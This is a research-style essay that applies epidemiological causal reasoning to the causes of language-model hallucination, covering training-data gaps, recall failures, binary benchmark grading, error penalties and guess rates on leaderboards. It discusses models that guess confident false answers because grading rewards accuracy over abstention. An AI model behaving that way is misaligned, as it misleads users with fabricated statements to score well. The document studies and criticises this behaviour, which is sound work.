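Temporality, the requirement that the cause come first, is the only viewpoint that Rothman and Greenland call inarguable. A gradient, in which the effect increases with the suspected cause, can come from another factor that rises with that cause. Plausibility and coherence concern the fit with existing knowledge, which may be wrong. In 1861 one writer cited the idea that vermin spread typhus as an example of a ridiculous claim, but body lice do spread it. The last two viewpoints are experiment and analogy. Rothman and Greenland give little weight to analogy because inventive scientists can find an analogy for anything.

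For the six explanations of hallucination, the most useful evidence would be:

| Candidate | Evidence that would support it | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Errors become steadily rarer as facts appear more often in the training text, and adding facts to one copy of a model reduces its errors about them | Gradient, experiment |
| Grading | Two copies of a model differ only in the penalty for wrong answers during training, and the copy with no penalty guesses more | Experiment |
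| Post-training | A model makes more confident errors just after a stage of training than just before it | Temporality |
| Decoding | Errors rise with the randomness setting while the model and the questions stay the same | Gradient, experiment |
| Weak self-knowledge | Models whose confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones make fewer confident errors, without knowing more facts | Specificity |
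| Architecture | Different designs trained on the same text have different error rates, and other methods confirm the difference | Experiment, consistency |

A developer can test a suspected cause of hallucination by training two copies of a small model with one difference between them. Researchers who study smoking can't run an equivalent experiment, because nobody can order a random half of the population to smoke. Training two copies of the largest models is often too expensive, so comparisons between finished products will remain common.

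Experiments can also support the wrong explanation. Rothman and Greenland imagine someone who believes swamp gas causes malaria and drains the swamps to test the idea. Malaria falls, as predicted, but because there are fewer mosquitoes. Similarly, if a developer fine-tunes a model on new facts and it makes fewer errors, the facts may be responsible, or the examples may have taught the model to give shorter answers. Fine-tuning a second copy on equally short examples without new facts would help separate the two explanations.

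The main alternative to a causal explanation is often a flaw in how cases were counted. Women who took oestrogen after the menopause had higher rates of endometrial cancer, which affects the lining of the womb. Some researchers suggested that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which led women to see doctors, who then found cancers earlier. If so, the association should have been strongest in women who had recently started treatment. Rothman and Greenland report that it was just as strong in long-term users, so earlier detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases.

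A post-trained model might seem to hallucinate more than its base model only because it writes longer answers. If so, the difference should disappear when researchers count errors per claim.

### Criticisms of the model

Krieger's essay, subtitled "Has Anyone Seen the Spider?", criticizes models of multiple causes, mainly the "web of causation" introduced in a 1960 textbook by Brian MacMahon, Thomas Pugh and Johannes Ipsen. Their diagram traced an outbreak of jaundice among syphilis patients to needles contaminated with hepatitis virus. It put the economy in the same sort of box as an injection and didn't explain what had produced the web. Krieger argues that such diagrams draw attention to the causes nearest the patient and away from social conditions, and that Rothman's pies also don't explain what produced the causes they show.

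The criticism applies to set (a). "Ready to answer when unsure" is one slice of the pie, and the pie doesn't show how the model came to be that way. Perhaps post-training rewarded confident answers because the developer wanted high benchmark scores to show the customers and investors who read leaderboards. A developer who looks only at the slice will retrain one model, but someone who asks what produced it may decide that the benchmarks have to change.

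MacMahon and colleagues' practical defence, which Krieger quotes, was that prevention does not require a full understanding of the causes, and that it is much easier to control a water supply than to breed people who resist infection. When Krieger and a co-author later called for more theory, Savitz (1997) replied with a paper titled *The Alternative to Epidemiologic Theory: Whatever Works*. Rothman's model can accommodate the objection, since an investigator can treat readiness to answer as an outcome and draw another pie for it. But the model does not require this step, and a developer with a release date may well skip it.

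The philosopher Alex Broadbent argues in *Philosophy of Epidemiology* (2013) that calling a disease multifactorial often amounts to listing its causes without explaining the disease. Surveys that name twenty causes of hallucination are open to the same complaint. Sufficient causes are better than a list because they specify which conditions must occur together, which gives them testable implications that a list lacks. For example, if abstention training reduced common falsehoods as much as invented abbreviations, the division between sets (a) and (b) would be wrong.

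Still, drawing the pies doesn't test them. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes Rothman's model as more important for concepts than for inference, because several mechanisms can fit the same observed effect. If a search tool halves a model's errors, it may have supplied facts the model never learned or corrected falsehoods it did learn, and the drop in errors won't show which. *Unraveling Causality* (2025) similarly distinguishes sufficient causes, which address "why does it happen?", from comparisons of outcomes with and without a cause, which address "what if?" A developer choosing a fix needs the second answer most, but the first helps decide which comparisons to run.

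Hallucination may also be several conditions under one name. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, the search for one necessary cause suits diseases such as smallpox, which doctors can define clearly and which a single virus causes, but not a variable collection of symptoms. Hallucination may be more like jaundice, which can result from hepatitis, gallstones or the rapid breakdown of red blood cells. A doctor with a jaundiced patient tries to find out which of these is responsible, and would gain little from knowing the main cause of jaundice in general.

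The single name "hallucination" is still useful for counting harm, because a user who believes an invented abbreviation is as misinformed as one who believes a popular myth. To find causes, it makes sense to split the cases, but not by the cause being tested. If researchers define "knowledge hallucinations" as errors due to missing knowledge, missing knowledge will explain all of them, whatever the data show. They need to sort the errors by something they can observe separately, such as how often each fact occurs in the training text, and then test whether adding the facts prevents the errors.

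## Testing the missing-knowledge explanation

If missing knowledge causes hallucinations, errors should become rarer as facts appear more often in the training text. Early evidence fits this prediction. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of how varied training text affects learning, credits Kandpal and colleagues (2023) with showing that a model's recall of a fact depends on how often its pretraining text mentions it. Du and colleagues (2023) found in an association analysis that GPT-4 hallucinated more on rarer terms. But rare terms may also be harder to explain, so missing facts may not explain all of that association. Better evidence comes from a proof that gaps in the training text lead to errors under certain conditions, and from experiments in which researchers control how often each fact appears.

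### The "is it valid?" test

Kalai and colleagues begin their proof with the task of judging whether a text is valid, which seems easier than writing one. In their examples, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error. Someone who has read nothing about either person can't tell which is which. The proof shows that a base model with the same difficulty will also write errors of this kind.

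They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts, which includes abstentions, and a set E of errors, and they assume that the training text contains no errors. Half the examples in the test are valid texts, in the same proportions as in the source of the training text. The other half are random errors. The model needs no extra training for this, because its own probabilities serve as its answers. A text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"), and let err be the probability that a text the model writes is an error. Then:

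err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A model can fail the test in two ways. It may give an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model gives this one more than twice that probability, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. Or it may give a valid text too little probability. Suppose the model puts the right total probability on all the texts at or below the threshold. The valid texts among them can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are no more than |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|. The rest of the total must be on errors. The last term, δ (delta), is the amount by which the model gets that total wrong.

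The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny when a question has many wrong answers, as a question about someone's birthday does. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, which makes the bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. The term δ is a weak measure of calibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, it could predict its training text better by raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and pretraining optimizes for better prediction.

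Suppose a user asks three models for someone's birthday. On questions like this, the source of the training text gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%.

| Model | 2·err_iiv | δ | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the date; gives it 90% of the time and otherwise abstains | 0% | 0% | None | 0% |
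| Has not learned the date; names a random one 90% of the time and otherwise abstains | 90% | 0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Has not learned the date; always abstains | 90% | 90% | None | 0% |

The last two models lack the same fact and do equally badly on the test, but only the one that guesses gives false answers. The other always abstains, while its training text rarely does, so its δ is large enough for it to avoid errors without violating the bound. The bound therefore ties missing knowledge to hallucination only in models that answer about as often as their training text does, which is roughly true of base models. Later training could change how often they answer, but it often doesn't, mainly because of how models are graded.

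The bound also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it, completing "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", but the last two words are the same in both, so the model makes the same prediction for each. It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI, an earlier version of the same work, describes a more modern case, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training text, as the preprint assumes, missing knowledge does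 not explain V3's errors.

### Facts that appear only once

The next step is to estimate how much a model has missed, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear in the notes only once. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen, and the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

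Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. In the best-known example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure leaves out the smaller terms. With δ at zero, they lower the minimum to about 19% for a billion training examples and about 8% for a million, so the guarantee is strong only for large amounts of text.

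The 20% also has to be a share of mentions, not of people. If 20 of 100 people appear once and the other 80 appear ten times each, only 20 of the 820 mentions are singletons, a rate of 2.4%.

The minimum error rate comes from people the model has never read about, and the singletons only indicate how many of those there are. The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, relies on the fact that a model's output cannot depend on a birthday it never saw, so that birthday can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that memorizes every fact it sees, even once, and so gets the singletons right. When it answers any other question, it chooses at random. Its error rate is very close to the singleton rate, so there is little room to prove a higher minimum.

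The result depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text gives a clue to the answer. Birthdays nearly meet this condition, but nationalities don't, because a name often hints at one. The training text must be free of errors, each fact must have only one wording, and users must ask about each subject as often as the text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues accept that these last three conditions are unrealistic, but they expect real error rates to be higher when the conditions fail. The result also assumes that the model is calibrated, but an uncalibrated model can have a lower error rate, as the model that always abstains does.

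The singleton rate explains well why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since the training text mentions them repeatedly. It explains invented references to books and articles poorly. Authors publicize their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so Kalai and colleagues would expect few singletons, yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database, which would make this a problem of storage or recall rather than missing text.

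Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model cannot avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. In Kalai and Vempala's 2024 mathematical framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and one that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. One of the 2024 bounds became weaker as the training text grew, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't weaken in this way, so more text alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still says new things. However, the framework treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, so it doesn't account for a model that has learned to add and can answer 17 + 38 correctly without having seen the sum.

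### Experiments on the frequency of facts

The proof applies to an idealized model, so we need to check whether real models behave the same way. *Facts in Stats* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to pretraining text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. The probability of a fact rose in many small steps, and these gains gradually faded unless the fact appeared again.

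Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton theory. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Such a model might hallucinate by giving a real film the wrong director. As Miao and Kearns raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Under the theory, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Miscalibration also rose, so the 50% result doesn't contradict the theory.

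They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. The missing-knowledge explanation predicts this trend, and the evidence comes from an intervention rather than an observed association. But the number of training examples stayed the same, so a lower singleton rate also meant more repetition and fewer different people. The experiment can't show which of these changes reduced hallucinations.

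Another of their experiments is harder to explain by missing knowledge. Late in the training of T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, although the extra copies contained no new facts and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Miao and Kearns think the repetition made the model overconfident about certain biographies, so it wrote more about those and less often about things it was uncertain of. However, they measured hallucination in text the model wrote freely, so a user who asks about a specific person might see no benefit.

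The timing of the repetition also had inconsistent effects. Late repetition helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Early repetition reduced GPT-2's hallucinations by 8–10% and did little for T5. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots, so a developer shouldn't expect the 40% reduction to carry over. The paper lists as reviewers "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the paper tests.

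### Facts that models learn but fail to recall

A model could get rare facts wrong even if it had learned all of them from its training text. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but couldn't retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For instance, a model may know that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first show there.

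GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts when they answered immediately and 11–12% when they could reason first. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. Among the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

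This weakens the argument from rarity. Errors become more common as facts become rarer, but we would expect that whether the model lacked the rare facts or had trouble retrieving them. More training text helps when facts are missing, while Calderon and colleagues recommend later training or more reasoning when the model has trouble retrieving stored facts. In their tests, reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

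The study's method somewhat favours its conclusion. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests with a long hint, but it counts as recallable only if the model passes all four tests without one. A model that fails one reverse question out of four therefore counts as unable to recall the fact. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training, so the results may not hold for local court records or town meeting minutes. Missing knowledge was still a big problem among smaller models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had failed to store 85% of the facts and the largest 23%.

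A stronger association can also override a fact that a model has learned. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model must pick either Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart as the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart. The model picks Clapton, possibly because its training text links him more strongly to Warner Bros.

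To test this idea, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people who had several facts in common. They then trained three existing models further, varying how often the text linked a shared fact to one person rather than the other. As the imbalance grew, the models increasingly favoured the person whom the text linked to the fact more often. On the researchers' scale, this preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2. The scale compares two candidate answers and does not measure how often a model hallucinates. Still, the result is a reason not to simply add text, because more mentions of a true fact can pull a model towards a wrong answer.

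### False text and misleading patterns

The proof assumes training text without errors, but real training text contains many. OpenAI's preprint treats these errors as a separate cause of hallucination, "garbage in, garbage out", and cites research in which models repeated errors from their training text. It presents the connection as obvious, so it offers no mathematics for it. It adds that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

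Errors learned from false text should become more common, not rarer, as the falsehood is repeated more often in the training data. Adding more text of the same quality could therefore reduce errors about obscure birthdays without weakening the myth about Edison and the light bulb. To measure the effect, researchers could train two copies of a model on text that is identical except for a popular falsehood corrected in one version, and then compare the answers.

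Training text can also mislead a model when every statement in it is true. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They made surnames predict some of the attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. They could set the strength of this link from 0, where the surname gave no clue, to 1, where it determined the attribute.

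As the link became stronger, the models recalled less about people in their training text. They also answered "I don't know" less often about people who were not in that text, even after fine-tuning on examples of that response. Methods for detecting hallucinations from a model's confidence or internal activity got worse too. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did not help.

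The fall in abstentions is less alarming than it looks. If the link has strength 0.9 and also holds for new people, a guess based on the surname will be right at least nine times in ten, and many users would rather have that guess than "I don't know". The loss of recall about known people is more worrying, because a model that follows the pattern will be wrong about the people who don't fit it.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. As a rough measure of association, they used how often the subjects of a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was greater, the models were more confident and gave the same answer more consistently, even when they were wrong. This part of the study is observational, so it can't rule out other differences between the questions as the cause.

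Missing knowledge only partly explains errors caused by misleading patterns. The model may well lack the fact about a particular person, but the pattern raises its confidence, so it may not treat the question as one it can't answer. A rule to abstain when confidence is low would then prevent few of these errors.

### How much missing knowledge explains

Missing knowledge is a good guide to where errors will occur but a much weaker guide to how many there will be, because a model that lacks a fact can abstain instead of hallucinating. For example, Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, then repeated the test with an added instruction to make a best guess if unsure, since only correct answers would receive credit.

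| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contained only the question, GPT-5-mini got slightly fewer answers right than o4-mini but made about a quarter as many errors. With an instruction to guess, its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model and its training were the same, so a lack of facts cannot explain the increase. Guessing also raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points, so abstaining had lost it some correct answers.

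Missing knowledge and readiness to answer both contributed to these errors, so a developer can work on either. But adding training facts or a search tool can't cover every question, because users will also ask about things nobody has published, such as the birthday of someone who has kept it private.

Yona and colleagues argue that, on factual questions with clear answers and no search tools, models have so far improved mostly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. Their main evidence is a plot of results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models rarely abstained and made many errors. Those that abstained more were right more often when they answered, but gave fewer correct answers in total. No model did well on both measures. Yona and colleagues also cite studies in which confidence scores separated right answers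 from wrong ones only moderately well.

The claim is plausible, and the growth in stored facts across the Gemma 3 family is consistent with it (Yona is also an author of that study). But the plot compares models and does not separate the causes of past gains. To do that, researchers would need the accuracy and guess rate of successive versions of a model on the same questions. Suppose accuracy rose from 40% to 60% while the guess rate fell from 90% to 80%. The error share would drop from 54% to 32%. The gain in accuracy alone would have brought it to 36%, so most of the improvement would be due to more correct answers. Even then, better recall could have produced some of those answers without any new facts.

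More recent results suggest that the pattern no longer holds for every developer. In the Artificial Analysis figures from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but had a far lower error share, which can't be the result of knowing more.

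## Testing the explanation from how models are graded

A model that lacks an answer can guess or abstain, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why so many models guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions.

### Why guessing wins

A random guess at someone's birthday will occasionally earn the point, but "I don't know" never will. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever a test-taker believes about the possible answers. Some response must earn the point, so the test-taker must believe at least one response has a chance above zero of earning it, while an abstention always scores zero.

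Suppose two models both know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, and each has a 10% chance of guessing any of the remaining answers correctly. One model abstains on those 300 questions and scores 70%. The other guesses, and on average scores 73% and makes 270 false statements. A ranking by accuracy would put the guesser higher.

The proof describes an ideal test-taker that knows the rules and always gives the response with the best expected score. Language models don't necessarily behave like that, so the proof can't show that grading made them guess. It does show that if developers select for accuracy among models that differ in how readily they guess, they will get the ones that guess more readily.

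### How common binary grading is

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring of ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know":

| Scoring method | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer in mathematics | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
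| Multiple choice and short answers | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Checks on whether the output follows instructions or repairs a program | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | A little |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair response that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, which is probably what "I don't know" would score.

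The ten benchmarks are influential, but they are not a random sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. For some of them, abstaining would make little sense. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a long summary without commas, and a model that tries and fails has not necessarily stated anything false. The pressure to make up facts must come mostly from the benchmarks made up of questions. Still, the survey supports the claim that binary grading was the norm in mid-2025.

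### Penalties and confidence thresholds

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives several examples, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The right deduction depends on how sure a test-taker should be before answering.

Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

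p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make t the threshold, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Penalty for an error | Equivalent credit for abstaining, with errors at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (binary grading) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |

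The preprint's penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold is a misprint. Its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. The last column shows another way to create the same incentive. If errors score 0 and abstentions score t, a test-taker should answer only when the chance of being right is above t.

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. On the SimpleQA benchmark, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each error, o4-mini scores −56 and GPT-5-mini scores −5 on a scale from −100 to 100.

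No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. The same fact can also matter more in one use than in another. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, contrasts a birthday that someone asks about casually with one that a hospital needs to verify a patient's treatment.

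Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each test question comes with its scoring rule. If the rule is hidden, the choice of penalty for errors partly decides which model wins, because a high penalty favors models that abstain more and a low one favors models that guess more. If the question includes the rule, one model can do well under any penalty by guessing when errors carry none and abstaining when it is high. With an instruction to guess if unsure, for example, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its earlier deficit came from its abstentions rather than from a gap in knowledge.

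### The open-rubric case study

To see whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to reduce hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and compares the two answers. The system returns the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't.

They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, with default settings and another language model as the grader. In one condition the prompt contained only the question. In the others it also stated how much credit an abstention would earn, at levels equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives average scores without the check and then with it:

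| Model | Question only, no penalty (accuracy) | Question only, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

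The error share is the difference between the first two columns. When the prompt contained only the question, the check cut it from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. That is a big improvement for most users, but accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer that cared only about accuracy would reject the check.

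When the rubric was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model chose the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points at zero therefore comes from having a second attempt, and isn't evidence that a check which abstains can raise accuracy. But the result shows that a system that knows the scoring rule can switch procedures, so it need not lose accuracy in order to be careful when errors are penalized.

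In the second column of scores, where the penalty was 1 and the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check still helped. An error penalty alone was therefore enough to favour the check, so developers could get that benefit without open rubrics. An open rubric also lets a model adapt to the penalty. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the rule.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also found that stated payoffs change how often models answer. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of questions and got 53% of those wrong. The researchers then used a prompt that set payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The prompt also asked for the model's confidence and listed a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, the model answered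 56% of questions and got about 36% of those wrong. When the researchers tested each part of the prompt separately, the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect.

The model still answered too often. Under that scoring, an answer is worthwhile only if it is at least 70% likely to be right, but only 64% of the model's answers were right. Kalai and colleagues saw the same problem with larger penalties. When the stated penalties were equivalent to 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error reduces guessing, but the model also needs to recognize which of its answers are doubtful.

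### Does grading make models guess?

These experiments change the prompt given to a finished model. They show that a model responds to stated incentives, and that a scoring rule can make a careful system look better or worse. But the explanation from grading is about how the model became so ready to answer. It is true only if developers act on binary scores and doing so produces models that guess more.

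OpenAI says in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. Grading could still be an indirect cause, because a scoring rule can influence a developer's decisions, and those decisions can contribute to a false answer months later. Showing that this happened requires evidence for each step.

There is reasonable evidence that developers pay attention to the scores. Google and OpenAI have published results on several of the ten benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues write that developers optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know, but their paper gives no data on how often a benchmark score decided which version a company released.

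Their own example suggests that developers don't always favor the more accurate model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though the newer model was less accurate on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini may have done better on other tests that mattered more to the company. Even so, a developer under the usual incentives produced a model with far fewer errors.

Evidence that binary grading makes models guess more is weaker still. All the large developers face much the same public benchmarks, yet in November 2025 *AA-Omniscience* reported guess rates of 81% for GPT-5, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Shared benchmarks can't explain that spread, although they could still have raised all three rates. The figures also show that binary grading doesn't make a high guess rate inevitable.

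The prompt in that benchmark told models to answer only if they were confident, and that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. Uncertainty about how errors would be judged therefore can't explain GPT-5's rate of 81%. The rate may reflect a habit from training, which would fit the explanation from grading, but it is equally consistent with the model being bad at judging its own confidence.

Developers also have commercial reasons to want a model that answers. Customers may dislike a chatbot that often says "I don't know", and raters may mark it down for the same reason. If benchmarks and customers both favour confident answers, their effects are confounded, and examining a company's finished models can't separate them. If customers matter more to the company, new benchmarks would do little to reduce hallucination.

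A developer could test the effect of selecting models by accuracy fairly easily. They could take 50 candidate versions of a model, pick the best five by accuracy and the best five by a score that penalizes errors, and compare how often each group guesses on new questions. If the two groups guessed about equally often, selection by accuracy could not explain much of the guessing. Grading can also affect a model through the rewards a developer uses in training, but testing that would take a different experiment.

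### Have leaderboards changed?

A change in how models are graded can help test whether grading causes hallucination, just as medical researchers sometimes learn about a cause when a law or a price changes. The 2025 preprint quoted a Stanford report's statement that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". The next edition of that report, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), includes AA-Omniscience among its factuality benchmarks. Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic also used a net score in 2026, with a penalty of 1 for each error.

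Artificial Analysis has gone further by putting the guess rate into its Intelligence Index, the overall score by which it compares models:

| Version of the index | Weight on AA-Omniscience accuracy | Weight on a low guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% |
| 5.0.1 (November 2026) | 10% | 5% |

VentureBeat reported the weights for version 4.0, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced those for version 4.1. The firm has kept the guess rate in its main index, but accuracy now counts for twice as much.

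The two parts together still discourage wild guesses. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% guess rate, one more answer raises the combined score only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right. The formula behaves oddly at the extremes. For example, replacing one of Claude Fable 5.1's abstentions with a correct answer would slightly lower the combined score, because the model's guess rate would rise. A model that never answered would get the full 5% for its low guess rate.

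Most of the index is scored differently. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam makes up 10% of the index and still gives credit only for correct answers. Kalai and colleagues want established tests like this one to change, because they doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh them. A model could do well on both tests by guessing on the exam and following the instruction to abstain on AA-Omniscience. Open rubrics are meant to reward roughly this kind of flexibility.

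The firm also runs a test of legal work, separate from the index, in which any material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. The test discourages fabrication more than it encourages abstention, because leaving out a required point also fails the task.

### Have guess rates fallen?

AA-Omniscience has now been in use for about a year, long enough to compare successive models from the same companies:

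| Company | Around the end of 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Anthropic | 58% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 36% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 51% (GPT-5.1) | 86% (GPT-5.5) | 50% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| xAI | 64% (Grok 4) | 17% (Grok 4.20) | – |

Most of the spring figures come second-hand from the website Live in the Future. The site also states that GPT-5.5 gave about 1.5 false answers for every correct one, but it divided the guess rate by accuracy, and the two have different denominators. With 57% accuracy and an 86% guess rate, the true ratio is about 0.65. The Grok 4.20 figure comes from Artificial Analysis's own leaderboard in April.

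Google's guess rate fell by a factor of eight in about a year, and xAI's also dropped sharply. Anthropic's fell and then rose again. OpenAI's was 81% with GPT-5, then fell to 51%, rose to 86% and fell to 50%. OpenAI researchers had published the argument against binary grading before GPT-5.5 came out, so accepting the argument evidently wasn't enough to keep the company's guess rate down.

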